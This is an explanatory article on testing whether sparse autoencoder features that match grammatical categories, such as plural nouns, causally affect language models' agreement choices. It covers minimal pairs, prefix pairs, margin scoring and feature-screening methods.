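# Causal tests of grammatical sparse features with minimal pairs

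## Sparse features, grammatical categories and the need for a causal test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rebuild those activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Some features are active almost only on words of one grammatical category, such as plural nouns, and may be part of the model's grammar. To check this, researchers run a causal test, in which they change the feature while the model runs and measure whether the model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form changes with it.

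Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give a typical case. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, an openly available English language model with six layers. In the first layer, they found that feature 134 takes high values on plural nouns such as "dogs" and low values on singular ones. After "The dogs that the woman sees", the correct verb is "are", not "is", but recording where feature 134 is active cannot show whether the model uses it to arrive at "are". So they took pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in the number of the subject and swapped the feature's values between them. This shifted the model's preference for singular or plural verbs in both directions, though lowering the feature on plural subjects worked better than raising it on singular ones. They also found that Pythia-70m has more features that mark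 plural nouns than features that affect the verb.

### From activations to features

In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each token of the input has its own vector of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Pythia-70m the vector has 512 entries, and layer ℓ updates it as follows:

$$r^{\ell} = r^{\ell-1} + O^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

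Here $O^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another, and $m^{\ell}$ comes from the multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last token into a score for each possible next token. In a sentence that begins "The dogs that the woman sees", the main verb must agree with "dogs", the second word, but the model computes the verb's probability from the vector at the last word, so attention has to move the information that the subject is plural there.

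Single entries of such vectors, often called neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, and the SAE is meant to pull these apart. It takes an activation vector $h$, either the residual stream itself or one of the contributions to it, and applies an encoder and then a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e)$$

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero; other SAEs achieve sparseness through a penalty during training. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 features for every entry of Pythia-70m's vectors, or 32,768 in total. Each column $d_j$ of the matrix $D$ is the direction of one feature. The feature's activation $z_j$, which is never negative, is how much of $d_j$ goes into the reconstruction at this token. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ only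 approximates $h$, and the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$ accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in that paper's SAEs.

Training makes this error small while keeping few features active. The objective has no term for grammar or for the model's later predictions. Therefore, if a researcher finds that a feature is active on "dogs", "children" and "cars" but not on their singulars, they have found a category match, which is a correlation between $z_j$ and a grammatical category, observed without changing anything in the model.

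### Information that is present but unused

A vector can carry information that never affects the output. Suppose that everything later in the network depends on $h$ only through $Wh$, where $W$ is a matrix, and that $Wd_j = 0$. Then $W(h + c\,d_j) = Wh$ for any number $c$. Feature $j$ could go from zero to its maximum without changing any prediction, even if its activation perfectly separates plural from singular nouns. Real networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, but similar cases are not unusual. Any vector detailed enough to distinguish "dogs" from "dog" contains information about grammatical number, whether or not a later computation depends on it.

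A model can use a property only if that property is extractable from its representations, but it doesn't necessarily use every property that is extractable. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They studied BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. A linear classifier could recover a noun's number with almost no uncertainty in every layer. Yet erasing number from the subject noun made BERT worse at choosing the verb form only when they erased it in the first eight layers. By the later layers, the information had already passed to other tokens, and the copy in the noun's vector no longer affected the verb. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it, and spurious if the property can be extracted from it but the model's predictions don't depend on it.

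BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions at the noun did not harm agreement, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the masked verb. Even when a direction is known to encode number somewhere, researchers therefore need to test it on the tokens where the model is supposed to use it.

### Probes, erasure and single neurons

The problem is older than SAEs. In the 2010s many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict part of speech, number or syntactic structure from a model's activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the model represents the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) drew on two objections to this practice. Hewitt and Liang had shown that a probe can score above chance even when its labels are linguistically meaningless noise. Ravichander and colleagues had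 found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

Elazar and colleagues proposed removing the property and measuring how often BERT still predicted the right word. They trained a linear classifier for the property on BERT's activations, projected out the direction it found, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most frequent label. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases, with 85 per cent accuracy against 59 for guessing the most frequent label, but erasing this information slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. These figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. On masked words, erasing phrase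 beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so BERT may still use this information slightly.

Their random control also shows that a large drop in accuracy is easy to over-interpret. The procedure had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions to erase the labels of grammatical dependencies, and accuracy fell to 7 per cent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 per cent, so most of the damage would have occurred whatever the directions encoded.

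In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) intervened on single neurons. They used a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested which verb form the network preferred. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92 to 48 per cent, and unit 988 played the same role for singular subjects. Number could also be decoded from the rest of the network, but this more diffuse code followed the most recent noun, so it favoured the wrong verb form when a noun of the other number, called an attractor, came between subject and verb. A probe applied at the subject would have found number in both places, but it would not have shown that long-distance agreement depended on two units.

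Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied this approach to transformers, mainly GPT-2, but set a neuron to the value it would have had with a subject of the opposite number instead of switching it off. They left the prompt unchanged and measured the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. The effects were close to zero in networks with random weights, so the result depends on training and not only on the architecture. In larger models, individual neurons had smaller effects and the mechanism was spread over more layers.

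This spread is one reason to turn to SAE features, which can capture in one direction what many neurons carry jointly. Marks and colleagues applied the same kind of measurement to features, with subject-verb agreement as their main test. However, the older problem also applies to features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, warns that a feature which predicts a property well need not be a variable the model uses. It also counts co-activation alone as weak evidence of a mechanism.

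### The test in four steps

Studies differ in the details, but the procedure has a common outline.

1. Choose a feature, or a small group of features, usually on the strength of a category match.
2. Choose sentence pairs. These may be minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the property under test and of which one is usually ungrammatical, as in the English test collection BLiMP. They may also be prefix pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", which call for different next words.
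3. Intervene on the feature during the model's run. One can set it to zero or to its average value (ablation), raise it above its present value (amplification), or give it the value it has in the other member of the pair (a swap, also called activation patching).
4. Measure how far the preference has moved, and compare this with a control.

The usual measure of preference is the margin between two log-probabilities:

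$$M = \log P(\text{grammatical form}) - \log P(\text{ungrammatical form})$$

Suppose that after "The teachers" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.01. The margin between their log probabilities is log 6, or about 1.79. If ablating a plural feature changes the two probabilities to 0.02 and 0.03, the margin falls by 2.20 to −0.41, and the model now prefers the ungrammatical form. If the ablation instead halves both probabilities, the margin remains at 1.79, so the intervention has changed the model's output but not its relative preference between singular and plural.

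Causal tests need a control because almost any change to an activation will shift some probabilities. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, ablate an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control to its sentence pairs. In some pairs the subject changes number, so the correct verb changes too. In others only an attractor changes, and the correct verb stays the same. An intervention that acts on the subject's number should shift the verb only in the first kind of pair.

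### What can come out

The simplest result is no effect, where the margin changes no more than it does under the control. The surplus plural features in Pythia-70m give this result. It is evidence against the model depending on the feature, but does not refute it, because Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a second pathway can take over when a feature the model ordinarily uses is removed.

As with feature 134, the predicted effect is a matter of degree. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped a group of 12 features between singular and plural sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. The verb form that suited the other sentence then scored higher in 175 of 304 cases. That is a majority, but they had used interventions to select those features.

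Even a strong intervention effect does not show that the model normally uses a feature that way. Solinsky and Pakhomov found another feature in Pythia-70m, number 961 in the fifth layer, that reliably promotes plural verbs when set to a high value on the last token. But in unmodified sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", its value follows the number of "woman", not "dogs", so the model cannot be relying on it to make the main verb agree.

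An effect may also be unselective. Hardy and Padó picked out features of GPT-2 that are more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. If such features detect violations, ablating them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of the grammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement, ablating 15 of them raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average and that of the grammatical sentences by 0.23. Ablating random features changed both by about −0.02. The chosen features therefore had an effect, but it was so similar for both kinds of sentence that the margin between them changed by only about 0.03.

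Finally, ablation can have the opposite of the expected effect. In the same experiment, Hardy and Padó tested island constraints, which limit the phrases out of which a question word can move. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.80 and that of the grammatical ones by 0.73, so the margin between them widened slightly, whereas the hypothesis was that it would narrow. The result is harder to classify for pronouns such as "himself" and "herself", which must match the noun they refer to. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.17 and that of the grammatical ones by 0.21, so the margin narrowed as expected, but the ungrammatical sentences became less probable instead of more probable. Whether this counts as a reversal depends on which quantity is scored. Hardy and Padó tested the ungrammatical sentences only for a rise in probability,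 so it is unclear how far the falls in either case exceed chance.

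## Sentence pairs and how grammatical preference is scored

Researchers calculate the preference margin from the scores of every word in a complete minimal pair, but from only the next verb in a prefix pair. The type of pair also determines whether a feature for the subject's number can differ between the pair's two members.

### Complete sentences

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is the standard English collection of complete pairs. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped under 12 phenomena such as subject-verb agreement and island constraints. Linguists wrote a template for each set, which fixes the order of the phrases. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Their grammatical and semantic labels let the script choose a subject and object that each verb can take. One pair is "These casseroles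 disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Twenty people judged five pairs from every set. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96.4 per cent of cases, and single judgements did so in 88.6 per cent.

To score a pair, one adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence and subtracts:

$$L(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

$$M = L(x_{\text{good}}) - L(x_{\text{bad}})$$

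The model gets the pair right if $M$ is positive, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Often the two sentences are identical up to the verb. The terms for those first words then cancel, and two parts remain. Write $c$ for the shared beginning, $v$ and $v^{*}$ for the grammatical and ungrammatical verb forms, and $r$ for the rest of the sentence:

$$M = \big[\log P(v \mid c) - \log P(v^{*} \mid c)\big] + \big[\log P(r \mid c, v) - \log P(r \mid c, v^{*})\big]$$

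The first bracket is the preference at the verb. The second measures how well the remaining words fit after each form, which may have little to do with the subject. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, a model may give "numerous" a much higher probability after "are" than after "is". It could then score "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" even if it gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats". They compared scores for complete sentences with scores that stop at the critical word, and the results were similar on average across many sets. But one older model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject-verb agreement with complete sentences, apparently because the words after the verb often overturned a correct preference.

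In a causal test, an ablation can change either bracketed term. If the margin of a complete pair falls, the researcher still has to check whether the drop occurred at the verb or at later words.

### Sentence beginnings

A prefix pair contains no ungrammatical text. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, made theirs out of SyntaxGym, an earlier group of English test suites. A SyntaxGym item on agreement comes in four versions:

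- "The author near the senators is good."
- "The author near the senators are good." (ungrammatical)
- "The authors near the senator is good." (ungrammatical)
- "The authors near the senator are good."

Both nouns change number between the two grammatical versions, one from singular to plural and the other from plural to singular. Arora and colleagues kept the grammatical versions, cut them off before the verb and gave both the same second noun, so that only the subject differs. The results are "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are".

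CausalGym draws on SyntaxGym rather than the much larger BLiMP because its tasks require pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per suite, so CausalGym treats the phrases in each item as slot fillers and recombines them to generate more examples. It has 29 tasks, 28 from SyntaxGym and a new one on gender agreement. CausalGym uses these tasks to compare methods of finding a causally effective direction, but does not test SAE features.

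Marks and colleagues used four sets of prefix pairs, which they adapted from the data of Finlayson and colleagues:

| Construction | Example | Verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |

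Each prefix has its own margin. $M_{\text{pl}}$ is the margin for "are" over "is" after the plural subject, and $M_{\text{sg}}$ is the margin for "is" over "are" after the singular one. Suppose an intervention makes "is" more likely relative to "are" by the same factor whatever the subject. Then $M_{\text{pl}}$ falls by some amount $a$ and $M_{\text{sg}}$ rises by $a$. With only plural subjects, this would look like a loss of agreement, so both margins are worth computing. Their sum, $M_{\text{pl}} + M_{\text{sg}}$, measures how much the choice of verb depends on the subject, and it doesn't change under this intervention. For the same reason, the sum isn't affected if "is" is more frequent than "are" overall.

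When the intervention is a swap, Arora and colleagues score it with a log odds-ratio. Let $b$ be the prefix on which the model runs, $y$ the verb that suits it and $y'$ the verb that suits the other prefix, and let $\tilde{P}$ be the probabilities after the swap:

$$\log\left(\frac{P(y \mid b)}{P(y' \mid b)} \cdot \frac{\tilde{P}(y' \mid b)}{\tilde{P}(y \mid b)}\right) = M_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{after}}$$

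The log odds-ratio is therefore the fall in the margin, and zero means no effect. A value of 3 could mean the margin fell from 4 to 1, so the model still prefers the correct verb, or from 2 to −1, so it now prefers the wrong one.

### Finding a feature and testing it

In a left-to-right language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. "The sisters bake" and "The sisters bakes" are identical through "sisters", so the activations up to that point are identical too. A feature that marks plural subjects at "sisters" therefore has the same value in both sentences, and it can't be found by comparing its activity across pairs like this one.

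Ablating the feature at "sisters" in both sentences can still test its effect. If the model uses the feature to choose the verb, "bake" should become less likely relative to "bakes", and the margin should shrink. Swapping the feature's value between the two sentences would do nothing, because the value is the same in both.

The feature does differ between "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". A researcher can find it by looking for activations that separate the two prefixes, and then swap those values to see whether the model's preferred verb form changes accordingly. Work on number features therefore relies mostly on prefix pairs.

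Complete pairs are suited to finding features that respond to the violation itself. Hardy and Padó averaged the difference in activity between the two sentences over all tokens. If the sentences differ only in "bake" versus "bakes", only activity at or after the verb can contribute to that average, and any response to the violation would have to occur there. Prefix pairs could not show such a response because they contain no violation. Complete pairs also cover phenomena that can't be scored at one critical word, including many of BLiMP's sets.

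Some complete pairs change the subject instead of the verb, for instance "The cat eats mice" and "The cats eats mice". A plural-noun feature is then active only in the ungrammatical sentence. If most pairs in a set had this form, an ordinary plural feature would look like a violation feature. Adding an equal number of pairs whose ungrammatical subject is singular removes this bias.

### A worked example

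The following invented numbers give the margin for "are" over "is" after a plural subject, first in the unmodified model and then after ablating one of two features.

| Prefix | Before | Feature A ablated | Feature B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| The authors | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| The sisters of the senator | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| The authors near the senator | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
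| Mean margin | 1.55 | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |

After "The sisters", the unmodified model gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is", since e³ is about 20. Without feature A, the ratio is only 2.2. The preference is much weaker but has not reversed, and the same holds for the other three prefixes. Accuracy is therefore unchanged, because it counts only the sign of each margin.

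Ablating feature B lowers every margin by 0.5. This is less than half the average effect of feature A, but it reverses the preference in the two sentences whose margins were already close to zero, so accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Feature A therefore has the larger effect on mean margin, while feature B has the larger effect on accuracy. Ablating feature B lowers all four margins equally, but both errors occur in sentences with an attractor, so accuracy could misleadingly suggest that the feature helps the model ignore attractors.

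The mean change can also mislead, because a few very large changes can account for most of it. The safest approach is to report the margins before and after the intervention for each construction, along with the share of pairs whose preference reverses.

The starting level also matters because an ablation can only remove a preference that the model has. On the CausalGym tasks, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, Arora and colleagues measured 62 per cent for the smallest Pythia model, 77 for Pythia-70m and 89 for a version with 6.9 billion parameters. If the model can't handle a construction, finding that a feature has no effect on it shows little about the feature.

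### Controls on the material

A sum of log-probabilities falls with every extra token, so the two sentences should have the same number of tokens. This is hard to arrange because tokenizers split words without regard to grammar. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token, while "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". The sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same number of entries from BLiMP's own vocabulary, but they may still have different numbers of tokens. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which includes BLiMP among its benchmarks, therefore compares log-probability per token. This average can disagree with the sum. Suppose a grammatical sentence of ten tokens has a total of −40 and its ungrammatical partner, with eleven tokens, has a total of −42. The sum is higher for the grammatical sentence, but the average is higher for the ungrammatical one, at about −3.8 compared with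 −4.0.

Length also affects the intervention in prefix pairs, because a swap requires matching tokens in one prefix to tokens in the other. Arora and colleagues match the last token of each phrase. Solinsky and Pakhomov give all the sentences within a set the same number of tokens, which speeds up their computations but prevents them from looking for mechanisms that sentences of different lengths share.

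The material should also include attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that can differ from the subject in number. Without one, as in "The sisters", a model that matches the verb to the last noun is always right. GPT-2's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sets was 22 points lower with an attractor than without one. For a causal test, the attractor should also stay the same across the prefix pair, as it does in CausalGym. Otherwise a swap may carry over the number of both nouns, making it unclear which of them changed the verb.

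Researchers should also test a feature on words they didn't use to find it. Marks and colleagues measured their groups of features on held-out data. They started at layer 2 because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to particular words, so they couldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. Arora and colleagues used 400 examples per task to find a direction and 100 others to test it. The two sets don't overlap, but they fill the same template slots, so a noun from the first can reappear in the second. This split shows that a result holds for new combinations of words. Researchers would have to keep some nouns and templates out of the first set entirely to show that it also holds for new nouns or sentence structures.

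*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded that their script sometimes produces sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both members of the pair are then equally implausible, so the difference between them still reflects grammar. This is a reasonable answer on plausibility but doesn't address diversity, since a feature that passes on a thousand sentences with nearly the same structure may be specific to that structure.

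Some features in Pythia-70m are this specific. Solinsky and Pakhomov first tested single sentence pairs like "The child plays" and "The children play", and found that feature 108 of the embedding layer, which seemed to mark plural nouns, mostly marks plural nouns for people. Feature 429 in the attention output of the fifth layer promotes plural verbs only if other words separate the subject from the verb, so a test on "The dogs" alone would miss it. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore used three of the four constructions from Marks and colleagues, leaving out the simple one, and added 200 pairs with long relative clauses.

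Results on unmodified models support the same conclusion. GPT-2 scored 97 per cent on BLiMP's pairs where the ungrammatical sentence has "who" without the gap it requires, as in "Danielle finds out who many organizations have alarmed Chad". It scored only 56 per cent on pairs with the reverse error, a gap after "that", as in "Nina has learned that most men sound like". Both sets concern the same rule, and someone who tested only the first would have concluded that GPT-2 has learned the rule.

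### Many verbs instead of one

The examples so far compare "are" with "is", but these verbs also form the present progressive ("is running"), just as "has" and "have" form the perfect ("has run"). A feature that affects these tenses could change the margin for one verb pair even if it has nothing to do with agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore measured preference over 367 verb pairs at once.

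They kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token when written in lower case with a leading space. They also removed words that are often nouns. After "The city", for example, "houses" could be a verb or part of "city houses", and its probability doesn't distinguish the two. To find these words, they ran a parser over 100,000 sentences and kept only the words it tagged as verbs more than 75 per cent of the time.

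For each verb $v$, they compute the log ratio of its singular form to its plural form after the intervention:

$$r(v) = \ln \frac{\tilde{P}(v_{\text{sg}})}{\tilde{P}(v_{\text{pl}})}$$

A positive value means the model prefers the singular. The logarithm keeps three very frequent pairs, "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do", from dominating the result, as they would in a sum of probabilities.

Rare verbs create the opposite problem, because their log ratios are noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005. To reduce this noise, each verb gets a weight based on the combined probability of its two forms before the intervention:

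$$w(v) = \frac{-1}{\ln\big(P(v_{\text{sg}}) + P(v_{\text{pl}})\big)}$$

There are also two penalties for changes other than number. The pair penalty $p(v)$ is 1 if the intervention leaves the combined probability of the verb's two forms unchanged, and less than 1 if that probability rises or falls. The idea is that a change of number should turn "makes" into "make", without making the verb itself more or less likely. The non-verb penalty $n$ does the same for the total probability of all tokens outside the verb list. The full score for one prompt is:

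$$\text{score} = n \cdot \sum_{v} r(v)\, p(v)\, w(v)$$

The weights vary much less than the probabilities. If the two forms of a verb have a combined probability of 0.1, its weight is 0.43. At 0.0001, a thousand times less, the weight is still 0.11. Suppose, with invented figures, that the auxiliary pairs "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do" have a combined probability of 0.1 each and the other 364 pairs 0.0001 each. The rarer verbs then carry about 97 per cent of the total weight. A feature could have no effect on the three auxiliary pairs and still get a high score, even though the model would produce those forms most often.

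The penalties also pull the score towards zero, because they multiply the log ratio that remains after the intervention, not the change in it. A score of zero means that the model has no preference between singular and plural, and a plural sentence starts well below zero, so the penalties alone can raise its score. Suppose a plural sentence scores −2 and its singular partner +2. A swap in the plural sentence leaves every log ratio unchanged, but disturbs the overall probability of verbs enough that the penalties together multiply the score by 0.6. The score rises from −2 to −1.2. Solinsky and Pakhomov express an effect as the share of the gap between the two sentences that the swap closes, here 0.8 out of 4, or 0.2. This equals their cut-off for an important feature, even though the preference for plural verbs hasn't changed. If a swap with the same side effects reversed every log ratio completely,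 the score would reach only +1.2 and the effect would be 0.8 instead of 1.

Their number features could still be real despite both problems, because a strong effect on the log ratios also produces a high score. Telling the cases apart would require separate log ratios for common and rare verbs, and the total probability of verbs before and after the swap.

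## How a feature is matched to a grammatical category

An SAE for one layer can have tens of thousands of features, and intervening on each of them across hundreds of sentence pairs takes a lot of compute. Researchers therefore rank the features with a score that is quick to calculate and test only those near the top. Some scores measure how closely a feature's activity follows a grammatical category. Others use the model's gradients to estimate the feature's effect on the output, and this estimate is already part of the causal test.

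### Scores based on activity

Hardy and Padó call their mean difference in activity across minimal pairs a sensitivity score. With $N$ pairs and $T$ tokens per sentence, the score of feature $j$ is:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right)$$

Suppose that, in two pairs of three-token sentences, a feature is inactive throughout both grammatical sentences but reaches 6 on the wrong verb form in one pair and 3 in the other. Its score is the total of 9 divided by the six token positions, or 1.5. In each layer, Hardy and Padó kept the highest-scoring features (15 for GPT-2). They drew their random controls from the other features with a non-zero score, so the controls also respond at least slightly to the difference between the sentences.

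Solinsky and Pakhomov instead compare all of a feature's values in singular prompts with all of its values in plural ones. They use Cliff's delta, which can be written for a randomly drawn plural value and a randomly drawn singular value as:

$$\delta_j = P(z_j^{\text{pl}} > z_j^{\text{sg}}) - P(z_j^{\text{pl}} < z_j^{\text{sg}})$$

If the plural values are 2, 4 and 5 and the singular values are 0, 1 and 3, there are nine comparisons. The plural value is higher in eight and lower in one, so delta is (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78. Solinsky and Pakhomov keep a feature if delta is above 0.7 or below −0.7. Without ties, a delta of 0.7 means that the plural value is higher in 85 per cent of comparisons.

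This cut-off can exclude features that cover only part of a category. A feature that is active on 60 per cent of plural nouns and on no singular ones has a delta of 0.6 and is dropped, even if the model relies on it for those nouns. In Pythia-70m's embedding layer, feature 108 mostly marks people, while feature 1173 mostly marks physical objects such as "lamps" and "trucks".

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) go well beyond grammatical number. They chose 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, and studied them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and edited each sentence to remove it. For instance, "My grandmother was a nurse" becomes "My grandmother worked as a nurse", which no longer has "be" as a linking verb. Their guidelines require the edited sentence to remain grammatical, but one of their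 examples, "He was able to stable the situation", is ungrammatical.

Their selection has three stages. They first calculate each feature's mean difference in activation between the original and edited sentences, and keep the quarter of features where this difference is largest in absolute value. They then count a feature as on in a sentence if its activation reaches a threshold, the feature's median over the corpus, and calculate two probabilities:

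$$\text{PS} = P(\text{on in original} \mid \text{off in edited})$$

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{off in edited} \mid \text{on in original})$$

PS stands for probability of sufficiency and PN for probability of necessity. Their harmonic mean is the Feature Representation Confidence:

$$\text{FRC} = \frac{2\,\text{PS}\,\text{PN}}{\text{PS} + \text{PN}}$$

Suppose a feature is on in 40 of the 50 original sentences and in 5 of the edited ones, and is also on in the originals of those 5. PS is then 35/45 (0.78), PN is 35/40 (0.88), and FRC is 0.82. The threshold is a weak point of the definition because a feature that is inactive in most sentences has a median of zero. Since a value equal to the threshold counts as on, such a feature would be on in every sentence. Presumably the actual calculation treats zeros differently.

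In the last stage, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, looks at where the ten highest-scoring features are active and judges whether they mark the phenomenon. Three linguists checked 290 of these judgements and agreed with 279. In ten of the 11 disagreements, GPT-4o accepted a feature that the linguists rejected. Jing and colleagues describe the linguists as the more lenient judges, but by these counts GPT-4o was more lenient.

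Matches can be very precise. One past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense test sentences and in none of 320 sentences containing words that end in "-er", "-ing", "-less" or "-ness". PS and PN, which Jing and colleagues call causal probabilities, measure how editing the sentence affects the feature's activity. They don't measure whether the feature affects what the model writes. The team intervened on features for only six of the 145 phenomena, so the match is the only evidence for the other 139.

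### One set of features, three rankings

The three scores can rank the same features very differently. The invented features below are measured at the noun, over many singular-plural pairs. For FRC, features A and B count as on whenever they are active, while feature C counts as on only when its activation is at least 6, its median.

| Feature | Mean difference | Cliff's delta | FRC |
|---|---|---|---|
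| A: 10 on a tenth of plural nouns, otherwise 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B: 0.5 on every plural noun, 0 on every singular | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C: spread evenly from 0 to 10 across singular nouns, and 2 higher on each plural | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Feature B separates singular from plural perfectly, but has the lowest mean difference because its values are small. Feature C has the highest mean difference and is higher for the plural in every pair, but its Cliff's delta is far below 0.7 because delta compares each plural with all the singulars, not just its own. A study that used mean difference would test feature C first, while one that used Cliff's delta would test only feature B. None of the three scores uses the verb.

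### Gradients as a partial causal test

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an activation changes slightly. It gives an estimate of what ablating a feature would do to the preference margin $M$. For feature $j$ at one token, with direction $d_j$:

$$\Delta M \approx -z_j\, d_j^{\top} \nabla_h M$$

If the feature's value is 4 and the margin rises by 0.3 for each unit of the feature, the estimated drop in the margin is 1.2. One backward pass gives $\nabla_h M$ for a prompt, and this gradient is used to estimate the drop for every feature in the layer, whereas actually ablating the features requires a separate run for each one.

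Marks and colleagues selected features in this way. Such features already have an estimated effect on the output, so it would be unsurprising if most of them passed a later causal test, and we can learn little from their pass rate about features chosen for a category match. The same is true of features ranked by how much damage ablating them does.

Solinsky and Pakhomov use both kinds of screening. A feature must pass the Cliff's delta cut-off, and its gradient must be among the 100 highest or 100 lowest at its token position. They then carry out the swap on the features that pass both screens and apply their cut-off of 0.2. Because the gradient screen also selects features, the share that passes this last step doesn't show how well Cliff's delta alone would have predicted an effect.

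### What gradient screening missed

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a feature's activation, whereas an ablation or swap usually makes a large change. Suppose the margin depends on the activation $z$ as $M = 3\tanh(z)$, a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. At $z = 3$ the slope is only 0.03, so the estimated drop from ablation is 0.09, but setting $z$ to zero actually lowers the margin from 2.99 to zero.

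Solinsky and Pakhomov found that gradients were less reliable than they had expected. In an early experiment, they took the 60 features with the strongest gradients and looked for ones that change the verb when set on the subject noun. In sentences such as "The man in the park", they found three plural-noun features in the first layer, numbers 47, 134 and 829. When the subject was inside a relative clause, like "managers" in "The athlete that the managers", they found only number 134. Full interventions later showed that 47 and 829 also had a strong effect in the relative-clause sentences.

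The screening also missed features in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, especially for subjects inside relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov then ran the full swap for every feature of the embedding layer, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama, and found more number features in both. The same search in Pythia-70m's embedding layer found none that the screening had missed.

They suspect that gradients shrink on their way back to the early layers. This would explain the misses if features from all layers are ranked in a single list of 100, but not if each layer has its own list, because shrinking all the gradients in a layer by the same factor doesn't change their order.

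These misses affect any estimate of how often category matches fail, because features that gradient screening removes are never causally tested and so count as neither passes nor failures. A low gradient is therefore not enough to classify a category match as causally inactive.

### When association predicts an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask what scores of this kind can reveal about the effect of an intervention. In their opening example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They rank features with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for correlations between features. Ablating the top-ranked feature raises the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, although the component removed is a quarter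 as large. The gradient predicted both changes fairly well.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and only from tasks where gradient-based selection had done better. The example shows that a strong score can occur with a weak effect, but not how often this happens.

They also prove that scores from unmodified prompts cannot, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a direction $v$ at right angles to the difference between them. Let $F$ be the function that turns activations into the model's output, and define for any number $t$:

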